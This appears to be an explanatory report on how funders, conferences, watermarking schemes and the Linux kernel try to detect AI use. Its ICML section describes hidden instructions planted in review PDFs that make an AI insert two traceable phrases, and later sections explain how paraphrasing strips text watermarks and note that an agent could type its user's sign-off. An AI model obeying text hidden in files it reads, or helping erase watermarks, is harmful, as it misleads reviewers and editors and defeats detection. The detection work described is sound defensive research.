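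Application numbers also rise for reasons other than AI. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% to 7,710 for 2027, after the council extended eligibility from seven to ten years past the PhD.

Other funders limit how many applications each institution may submit. UKRI sometimes does this, and in September 2026 it announced that it would do so more often where it expects high demand. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, writes that limits on individuals are very rare and that institutional limits move selection to universities, which may be less experienced at it and more biased. A university can then choose one researcher's proposal over a colleague's before any outside expert has read either.

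A more radical suggestion, reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, is to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the team's record. Whether AI wrote the proposal would then matter less, but researchers without much of a record would be at a disadvantage.

UKRI also plans to use in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards, and it bans AI during them. Applicants who had only skimmed a chatbot's draft would struggle to show an interviewer that they understand their project. Someone who took the idea from a chatbot and then mastered it would pass, but that is within UKRI's rules, which allow AI to help with ideas.

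## Peer review: hidden instructions at the ICML 2026 conference

A conference is better placed than a funder to detect AI use, because it supplies the papers its reviewers work from and can hide instructions in them. A funder receives a finished application and has to guess from the wording how the applicant wrote it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in papers sent to reviewers in 2026. ICML is one of the largest conferences in its field, and acceptance there counts for about as much as publication in a journal. Submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when 17,886 reviewers had to judge them.

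### Two rules for reviewers

In 2025 ICML banned its reviewers from using AI. The organisers then surveyed past reviewers, but only 74 people answered. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed AI. For 2026 the organisers wrote two policies. Policy A banned AI at every stage, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

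Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% chose A, 34% chose B and 50% accepted either, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study written partly by the organisers. The organisers put nobody who had chosen B under Policy A. Some reviewers had a reason to accept the ban even if they disagreed with it, because authors who insisted on Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to follow it when reviewing. Another 486 reviewers, recruited after reviewing had begun, had to follow Policy A without being offered a choice.

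### Two phrases out of 170,000

Before sending out the papers, the organisers added an instruction to each PDF that a human reader would not see but an AI processing the file would. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than one chance in ten billion of being picked. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would submit both phrases without knowing their significance.

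Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person then checked every match, because a reviewer who had noticed the instruction might have quoted it as a warning. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers under Policy A. The organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of each one's reviews.

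The heaviest penalty was the rejection of 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. ICML requires each submission to have one of its authors nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's work in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role, and the organisers rejected the papers for which they were nominated. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so no paper was rejected because of them.

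Reviewers under Policy A wrote nearly five reviews each on average. The check caught 506 reviewers and flagged half or fewer of the reviews by 455 of them. Most of those caught had therefore either used AI for only some of the papers they reviewed or escaped detection on the others.

### Why honest reviewers were safe

ICML based its method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The organisers choose a phrase at random, so whatever an honest reviewer writes can match it only by chance. A detector that judges writing style can repeatedly accuse the same honest reviewer.

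Suppose the list contains N phrases, the organisers draw one of them for a review, and an honest reviewer happens to use k phrases from the list. Then

probability of a false accusation = k/N.

This holds for any style of writing, because the draw is independent of the reviewer's habits, which affect only k. In one version of the method, the hidden instruction tells the AI to open its review with an invented citation, made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years, which gives 109,989 possible citations. A review can open with only one of them, so even a reviewer who always opens with a citation has at most a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching. If the phrase can appear anywhere, k can be larger, so the method doesn't flag a review that contains too many phrases from the list.

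Small risks of false accusation add up when a conference checks tens of thousands of reviews. Another version of the method prescribes roughly the first five words of a review, with 1,200 possible combinations. If every honest review began with one of these combinations, checking 53,000 reviews would produce about 44 false accusations. Rao and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false accusation across all the reviews.

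The usual way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. With 10,000 reviews and a permitted family-wise error rate of 1%, each review gets a risk of one in a million. But a review containing a single citation from the list already has a risk of 1 in 109,989, so the test could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues add up the risks that the reviews actually carry:

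family-wise error rate ≤ (phrases from the list found across all reviews)/N.

The organisers count these phrases without looking at which one they assigned to which paper. If the total is too high, they exclude some reviews or phrases from the test until it is low enough. For example, 10,022 reviews from the ICLR conference in 2021, before ChatGPT, contained an average of 0.032 of the listed citations each, or about 320 in total. Dividing that total by 109,989 gives a family-wise error rate of at most 0.3%. At that level of control, Rao and colleagues' test made no false accusations on these reviews or on 28,028 from 2024.

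ICML required two phrases to match, which lowers the risk much further. Agarwal and colleagues put the family-wise error rate at 0.0001 for the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. For example, if every one of those reviews contained eight phrases from the list by coincidence, the chance that a given review included both of its assigned phrases would be 8/170,000 × 7/169,999, or about 1 in 500 million. Across all the reviews, that adds up to about 0.0001.

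So if no reviewer had used AI and ICML had repeated the whole check 10,000 times with new phrases, it would have expected to accuse anyone in only about one run. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 530 reviews in a single run. The calculation covers only coincidental matches, so the organisers still needed the manual check to clear reviewers who had quoted the instruction.

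In Bull and Watson's terms, the two phrases are hard evidence, because they almost never appear in a review unless an AI has read the file. The conference created this evidence without having to ask the reviewer for it. But a review without the phrases is no evidence that the reviewer kept the promise.

### What the check missed

The organisers wrote that their method was "not a difficult measure to circumvent", and that people had known about it for almost the entire review period. They thought it might catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to an AI and paste in its output. A reviewer can avoid detection by finding the hidden instruction or rewriting the AI's text, and some models don't follow such instructions. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed them more than 80% of the time.

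Kim and colleagues measured AI use at the same conference in two other ways. After the reviews were finished, they surveyed reviewers anonymously, and 1,311 replied. They also ran the detector Pangram on a sample of reviews by people whom the organisers had randomly assigned to one of the two policies after they accepted either.

| | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (some AI allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
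| Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The Policy B column shows that the hidden instruction detects little AI use. Nearly all of those reviewers used AI, and they were allowed to give it the paper, yet the phrases appeared in only 2.9% of their reviews. The phrases will not normally appear when a reviewer has a chatbot explain a theorem, or polish a paragraph without seeing the paper.

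The survey left out the reviewers whom ICML had already caught, so the 22.5% who admitted using AI under Policy A had all gone undetected. If that rate held for everyone under the policy, about 2,400 more reviewers broke their promise, and the check caught roughly one in six offenders. This estimate is rough because fewer than one reviewer in ten answered the survey, and offenders may have been less willing to reply. Many of those who admitted using AI may have done something minor, since the most common uses among all reviewers were polishing text and understanding the paper. Pangram's figure is higher, partly because it includes reviews that mix human and AI writing.

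The figure of 795 is therefore a lower bound on the number of reviews that broke the rule. The ban still had some effect, since the share of human-written reviews was about 13 percentage points higher among reviewers randomly assigned to Policy A than among those assigned to Policy B. But AI use was easy to hide. A reviewer who rewrote a chatbot's criticisms in their own words would have passed, and some survey respondents called the detection method "already obsolete" because both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

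### Is it fair to set a trap?

The AI conference NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers for its 2026 meeting, and some of its reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who says such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text.

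Shah is not a neutral judge of his own method, but ICML has a better defence than the method's popularity. Nearly all the reviewers under Policy A had agreed to the ban, and the organisers had announced in December 2025 that they would use automated tools to look for AI use. The instruction gave no one a reason to use AI, and it affected only people who gave the file to an AI. This defence is weaker for Policy B, which allowed reviewers to give the paper to an AI. About 1,000 of those reviews contained the organisers' planted phrases, and some of the reviewers may have broken no rule.

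Rejecting the papers is harder to defend because it also punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong. One reply is that each team owes the conference a review for its paper, which the nominated author provides on everyone's behalf. The organisers had also asked past reviewers whether people who demand AI-free reviews should have to write them, and reported that everyone saw this reciprocity as fair. But that is a different question from whether a joint paper should be rejected for one co-author's lapse.

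The organisers may have wanted a harsh penalty because their check caught so few offenders, as in Wu and colleagues' model of online platforms. ICML's statistics almost eliminated the risk of punishing a wrongly accused reviewer, but the organisers knew that some innocent co-authors would lose a paper.

### Altered papers and wrongly suspected authors

Conferences forbid authors to hide instructions in papers, as the organisers did. Nair, writing on the website of the editing company Enago, points out that ICML's ethics statement compares an author who plants a prompt to one who tries to bribe a reviewer. The organisers' instruction, however, requests only two meaningless phrases and does not try to change the verdict. Still, a reviewer who finds hidden text may not know who put it there and has good reason to suspect the authors. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026)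 reports that authors' prompts for AI reviewers have even appeared in published papers.

Auer was one of the reviewers who wrongly thought authors had planted the prompt. He saw the text after converting a PDF into a Word document, and he initially rejected the first NeurIPS paper he was reviewing. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion about it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own.

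The NeurIPS committee said it replies to every reviewer who reports a prompt and tells them not to penalise the paper. That doesn't help an author whose reviewer lowers the score without reporting the prompt. The family-wise error rate does not count such cases, because it measures only false accusations against reviewers. A conference could reduce the harm by telling all reviewers in advance that it may have inserted any hidden text they find, though more of them would then look for it.

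### What NeurIPS changed

The phrases at NeurIPS also seem to have been less well chosen. One example given by The Transmitter, "The claims of the paper", is something an honest reviewer could easily write. If the conference used a few stock phrases for every paper, as Atito's experience suggests, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, because it depends on a separate random draw from a long list. The committee declined to discuss details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

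The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes a planned experiment in which each reviewer could use AI on some papers but not others, and could use only a model supplied by the conference. The conference also tells co-authors which of them are reviewing, so they know whose conduct could affect their paper. Only grossly negligent reviewers, such as those who submit placeholder reviews, risk having their papers rejected, and they first get a chance to fix the problem. This penalty depends on the quality of the review, which the organisers can judge without knowing whether an AI wrote it.

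ICLR had taken a different approach for its 2026 conference, letting reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, holding them responsible for whatever it produced, and announcing penalties for those who broke the rules. Like authors' statements to journals, such a rule depends mostly on what people choose to admit.

A conference can't use hidden instructions to check authors in the same way, because authors don't start from a document that the conference provides. NeurIPS used Pangram to screen its position papers instead.

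To test how much a ban on AI in reviewing protects authors, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 1,686 papers whose authors had allowed AI and moved them to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0% of these, compared with 26.5% of the papers that stayed under Policy B, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. Because many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment can't show what would happen if nobody used AI. It also doesn't measure the harm to authors who asked for Policy A to keep their unpublished work out of chatbots. That harm occurs when a reviewer uploads the file, whatever score the paper gets.

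Some survey respondents wanted conferences to provide a model that logs how reviewers use it. This could protect confidentiality and let organisers see what reviewers had asked the model to do. But Kim and colleagues note that reviewers could still use other tools, which the conference would not log.

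## Watermarks placed in text by the model

ICML could catch reviewers because it controlled the file they gave to the chatbot. Journals and funders don't control what authors give a chatbot, but the company that runs it can watermark its text by adjusting how the model selects words. The company can later test a document for that watermark. Some of the largest AI companies now do this, mainly because EU law has required it since August 2026.

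### Counting the favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Watermarks depend on choices between words that would serve equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "grey" and "overcast" in a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and".

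Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, a random number generator seeded with a secret key and the preceding text splits the vocabulary into a "green list" of favoured tokens and a "red list" of the rest. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, and the model then samples the next token as usual. The text reads like ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens were green.

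The test compares that count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and G is the number of green tokens in the text. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and γ is 0.5. Text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the passage contains 130, z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as a threshold, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000.

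If the author rewrites part of the passage and the count falls to 115, z is only about 2.1. About one unmarked passage in 60 scores that high, so an institution could not fairly accuse anyone on that basis. You would expect a count of 115 if half of the original 200 tokens no longer carried any signal. The author can get there by changing fewer than half of the words, because each list depends on the text before it, so changing a word also spoils the evidence from the words that follow.

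The length of a text affects detection as much as editing does. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the unedited passage, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens and 8.5 for 800. The test can therefore give a clear result for a grant application but not for a single paragraph.

The key decides which words are favoured, so a plain or repetitive style doesn't make an honest author look suspicious, as it did with some older detectors. A text that repeats the same phrase many times can still distort the result, unless the software counts the phrase only once. If it does, a funder testing 50,000 unmarked applications at z > 4 would expect one or two false flags.

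### SynthID-Text and OpenAI's change of course

Raising the scores of green tokens slightly changes what the model writes. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this. It replaces only the random number used to pick each word with one computed from the key, so each word keeps its original probability. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi and sees the list of moves can work out that they came from pi.

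Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, belongs to this family. The software draws several candidates for the next token and gives each a score that depends on the key and, usually, the four preceding tokens. It then chooses among the candidates by a knockout tournament based on these scores. The detector averages the scores in a text instead of counting green tokens. Google tried the method on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant loss of quality in users' feedback, according to *Watermarking* (2026).

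OpenAI had also built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Search Engine Journal reports that in an OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked their text. A company that marks text while its rivals don't may lose customers to them, which helps explain why marking spread only after the EU required every provider to do it.

### The EU's marking duty

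Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

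The law requires solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out what that means for companies that sign it. The Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but signing gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the part on marking.

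For text, the Code requires that:

- free-form text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, carries a watermark
- text inside a PDF, Word or HTML file carries signed metadata as well
- providers offer a free way to check for their marks, though for free-form text they may limit it to verified experts until the technology improves
- different providers' detection systems work together to some degree by 2 February 2027.

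Manuscripts usually reach an editor as PDF or Word files, but the files' metadata is unlikely to reveal AI use. Copying a chatbot's answer into another document preserves the watermark but not the metadata.

Article 50(2) makes the AI company responsible for marking the text. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a business using the model does not need to add its own watermark, though it may have a separate duty to label what it publishes. Article 50(2) doesn't require an author to tell a journal anything.

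### Who marks text and who can check it

| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere, only for business customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

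Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists every model from Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 as supported, though some older models may not mark text reliably under all settings. OpenAI announced its scheme, textGrain, in October 2026 and said marking in the EU would begin within weeks.

Because of these differences, an American who drafts a grant application in ChatGPT probably leaves no watermark, while a colleague who uses Claude does. An agency that tested for watermarks would mostly catch people who had chosen one company's product.

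The institution also has to get access to a detector. Anthropic's preview is open to regulators, the media, independent researchers and educational organisations, among others. A university could apply, but neither Anthropic's list nor the Code's names journals, patent offices or grant agencies. Each detector recognises only its own company's mark, so an editor would need several. If three independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, about 3% of human texts would receive at least one flag.

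The Code requires providers to delete a text immediately after checking it, which matters for unpublished manuscripts. They must also supply a signed, time-stamped result on request, which an editor could show to the accused author.

### What survives editing

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises some figures OpenAI has published for textGrain. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

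The mechanism makes such a steep drop plausible. In SynthID-Text, a token's score usually depends on that token and the four before it, so one changed token can spoil five scores. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the scores (0.75⁵) stay intact. OpenAI's scheme differs in its details and deliberately gives up some detectability by limiting how far the key controls the choice of words, so that answers to the same prompt stay varied. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses the resulting loss of detectability.

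Independent tests of SynthID-Text agree that rewriting greatly reduces detection but disagree about how well the mark is detected beforehand. *SAMark* (2026) reports detection of 99% or more before any attack and between 23% and 53% after three different attacks, at a 1% false positive rate. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the detector recognised only 20% of marked texts before paraphrasing and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts it had recognised. Both tests used research versions of the method, and the gap between 99% and 20% shows how much detection depends on the settings.

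Outsiders don't know which settings the companies use. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection was little better than guessing. They could not repeat this on Claude or Gemini, because nobody outside the companies can compare marked and unmarked output from the same model. Outsiders also can't confirm Anthropic's assurance that its mark can't be traced to a user. A company that gave each customer a different key could identify which customer a text came from by checking which key fits.

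Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without badly damaging the text. They prove that no strong watermark can exist if the attacker can judge the quality of a text and make changes that usually preserve it. They expect attackers to meet these conditions more easily as models improve. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, also says that removing marks like the one he proposed takes only a little extra work.

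The theorem doesn't protect people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. They are the same careless users whom ICML's hidden instructions caught.

Researchers are trying to make watermarks harder to remove. *SAMark* ties its signal to the meaning of the text instead of individual words, and its detection rate barely changed as attacks grew stronger. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites research showing that watermarks that are harder to remove are easier to forge. Forgery could make a person's own writing test positive, so a watermark that is harder to remove might catch more offenders but also expose honest authors to false accusations.

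### What an intact mark cannot show

Text contains a watermark only if the software that chooses the model's words adds one. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

A watermark also needs a choice of words. Where only one continuation is right, as in much code, a formula or a step in a formal proof, the key can't affect the output. Claude marks a program's comments more readily than its code.

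Ideas carry no watermark. A paper whose central hypothesis came from a discussion with Claude will test negative if its author wrote every word. But if a researcher works out everything unaided, writes the paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will carry a full-strength watermark, because Claude chose every English word. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

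An institution that treats a watermark as proof that a model wrote a paper would wrongly accuse a researcher who only used the model to translate it. The researcher may have broken no rule, since some funders, such as UKRI, don't ask about translation. Light proofreading is less of a problem because a few corrected words rarely produce a detectable signal.

### Use to an examiner, a grant officer and an editor

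A patent examiner would gain almost nothing from a watermark, since inventorship doesn't depend on who wrote the application. The molecule that Insilico's software proposed would reach the patent office as a chemical structure, which contains no text to watermark.

A grant officer is better placed to use a watermark, because applications are long and NIH rejects those that AI has substantially developed. A strong watermark throughout the research plan would be good evidence that a model produced the wording. It wouldn't show whether the applicant had dictated the argument first, so the officer would have to ask for drafts or an interview before rejecting anything. The officer also needs to know the error rate at the threshold in use, since OpenAI's 80% figure comes with a 1% false positive rate. *TextSeal* (2026) prefers a plain statistical test to SynthID-Text's trained detector because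 a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

Watermark detection is most useful to journals that require authors to say whether they used AI. If an author answers that no AI created or edited the manuscript, and a well-calibrated test finds a strong watermark across several pages, the answer is probably false. A co-author may have used Claude without telling the others, so the editor should ask the whole team about the result. If the author has declared AI editing, the same result adds no information.

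None of these offices should give any weight to a negative watermark test, because the author may have used no AI, used an unmarked model, or rewritten a marked model's text. Hiding AI use from the test therefore takes little time or money.

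## Code review: the signed patch in the Linux kernel

Watermarks are hard to detect in code, so software projects that want to know about AI involvement mostly have to ask contributors. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, takes code from thousands of people, many of whom its maintainers have never met. For two decades the project has required a named person to sign every change. In February 2026 it began asking contributors to label changes made with AI help. Eight months later its leading maintainers agreed to drop the label but keep requiring the signature.

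### Two patches written by an AI

A patch is a proposed change to the code. The contributor emails it to a public mailing list with a changelog, which is a short explanation of the change. Other developers review the patch and often ask for revisions. The maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel then accepts it and passes it up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and merges changes into the main version.

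In 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin described a patch that had gone through this whole process. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, a large language model (LLM) wrote the entire patch, including the changelog. Levin reviewed it, and it became part of Linux 6.15 under his name. LWN later reported that the maintainer who accepted it was among the developers surprised to learn how Levin had made it. The kernel did not yet have a rule about such patches, so Levin had not broken one.

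The second patch came from Torvalds. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) collects several reports of how he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a slowdown when many processors read the same file. By his account, the agent wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the benchmarks himself. One artificial test ran 23 times faster, though he expected no real workload to gain that much.

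Torvalds sent ten patches to the mailing list in October 2026. Reviewers found a race condition (a bug whose effects depend on which of two operations finishes first) and raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory. Torvalds then handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. Other people had to find the faults even though the patches carried the most senior signature in the project and disclosed the use of AI.

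### What the signature certifies

Every patch carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a person's name and email address. By adding it, the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the project adopted in 2004 after a lawsuit alleged that Linux contained another company's code. The signer certifies one of the following:

- They wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
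- They built on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows this.
- Someone who made the same certification gave them the code, and they have not changed it.

The signer also accepts that the project will keep a permanent public record of the contribution and the signature. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another signature, so a merged patch lists everyone who handled it.

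The certificate covers the right to submit the code, not whether the code works. The Linux kernel's 2026 document on AI assistants reserves the signature for humans and also requires whoever submits the patch to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for the contribution.

Maintainers cannot even check directly that a human signed a patch. The signature is a line of text, and an agent with access to its user's email account could type the user's name.

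### A rule without a promise to enforce it

The surprise over Levin's patch led to an argument about labels. In July 2025 David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag for any tool that had created a patch, including Coccinelle, which kernel developers had long used to make the same edit in many files. Levin preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" tag. Steven Rostedt suggested crediting an AI for non-trivial help, like any other developer.

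Kees Cook (2025) answered Rostedt with a mock signature for an LLM, using an email address that indicated the LLM had no legal standing. His practical objection was that developers who used Coccinelle already described it in the text of the changelog, and he thought AI tools belonged there too.

Levin (2025) asked where autocompletion becomes authorship, since the same tool can complete a variable name or write a whole function from a comment. Nobody found a clear dividing line. Rostedt replied that developers should certainly document a tool that came up with an algorithm they would not have thought of. That test is sensible, but only the developer can tell whether a patch meets it.

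Torvalds wanted a minimal rule, and Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him arguing in November 2025 that it should not "treat AI as anything special at all". At that year's Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 senior developers, participants agreed that a human must be responsible for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. They did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Levin offered to write up these positions but did not commit to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

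Torvalds defended this approach in January 2026, when Lorenzo Stoakes pushed for stronger language about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made patches. He replied that people who send slop would never label it. "The documentation is for good actors", he wrote in a message reproduced by Briefly's *Linus: Stop making issue of AI slop in kernel docs*. The document's history log shows that he merged it on 10 February. It shipped with Linux 7.0 in the spring.

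### Three wordings in one year

The document asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag, but the wording has changed twice.

| Version | What contributors should add |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, merged February 2026 | "Assisted-by:" with the agent and model version, for example "Claude:claude-3-opus" |
| Simplified version, proposed July 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM" |
| Current version, after the October 2026 summit | No tag |

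Each Linux release includes its own copy of the documentation, so the older wordings still circulate. The original rule was also somewhat inconsistent. The document on AI assistants said contributions "should" include the tag, while the general instructions for submitting patches, quoted in a July patch by Jeff Layton, said contributors "need to" add it and that leaving it out might impede acceptance.

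Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, explained the original reasons on the mailing list, in the thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws, the project could find the code that the model had written. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever prove useful.

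Christian Brauner complained that the kernel's history was turning into free advertising for AI companies, and he responded with the shorter tag. That tag could serve neither of the uses Corbet had listed, because "LLM" does not identify a model.

Konstantin Ryabitsev had an agent record what it had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would have given reviewers more information than either official wording, and an agent is less likely than a person to forget the note. A contributor can still delete it before sending the patch, and a maintainer can delete it before applying the patch. When Corbet proposed the simplified tag on the mailing list on 22 July, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags.

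### Who adds the tag

On 1 July, Corbet counted 706 tagged commits (individual changes) in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 commits that went into Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag, or about 10%. That 10% is higher than the share of manuscripts with an AI statement at most medical journals, and far lower than the share at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

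The doubling could mean that more developers were using AI or that more were disclosing it, and the tags don't show which. The maintainer who stripped the tags also lowered the count, even though his contributors had complied. In September, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for the size of an early 7.3 test version. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel had a tag for checking this. So many contributors left it out, however, that a count would not have shown whether he was right.

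The number of patches that involved AI is unknown. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the October summit that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. If AI helped with 90% of the changes in 7.3, about one in nine of the AI-assisted changes had the tag. That share would be one in five if AI helped with half of the changes, and one in two if it helped with a fifth. The share of patches involving AI is probably lower than 90%, because Airlie's guess was about people, and someone who uses an agent for one patch may write the next by hand. Detectors provided an estimate of AI use for journals, but they can't do the same for code unless they work much better on it than watermarks do.

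Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that some contributors had never read the disclosure rule and others deliberately left out the tag. Laurent Pinchart (2026), who wanted more disclosure, told the mailing list that he used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. Contributors therefore had a reason to omit the tag, since disclosing AI use might mean a longer wait for review.

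In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) answered on 2 July, Vlastimil Babka argued that if a maintainer confronts someone whose patch shows every sign of coming from an LLM, the contributor can deny it and "there is no definite proof". He thought this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management code. Because the rule penalised only people who disclosed, he expected contributors to stop disclosing.

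Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable releases, disagreed at the time. He wanted the tag to signal that a patch needed a different kind of review, and said that if a contributor lied when he asked, "that's on them". By October he supported removing the tag.

### Dropping the tag

The 2026 summit met in Prague on 8 October. Corbet told attendees to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed of using AI and worried a compulsory tag would scare them away from the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but attendees agreed to remove it, and Levin posted the patch the next day.

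Thomas Gleixner suggested, half in jest, a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Developers who write their own code might well welcome that, but the promise of extra attention would also tempt developers who used AI to add the tag.

Pinchart argued for some replacement, since clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Torvalds told him sarcastically to give up compilers and write his patches in assembler, the low-level language that compilers produce. The comparison doesn't fully answer Pinchart's argument, because a compiler translates logic the developer has already written, while an agent may supply the logic itself. Kroah-Hartman had wanted to review patches of that kind differently.

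Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and attendees at the summit suggested explaining it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The mailing-list archive keeps these letters, but they don't stay with the code as the changelog does, so anyone tracing a fault years later would have to search the archive for them.

*Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the blog LPAR, argues that this makes AI-written defects untraceable and could make the kernel's licence unenforceable. The US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the parts of a work that an AI generated, and the post reasons that if nobody can do so, nobody can claim copyright. The argument about defects has some merit, although a record covering a tenth of patches would have helped trace few of them. The copyright argument goes too far, because people wrote most of the kernel before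 language models could, and the tag never showed which lines of a patch came from an AI.

### Bans and how to enforce them

Other projects have stricter rules. Gentoo, which packages Linux and other software, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns. The ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, so the kernel it distributes can still contain patches like Levin's.

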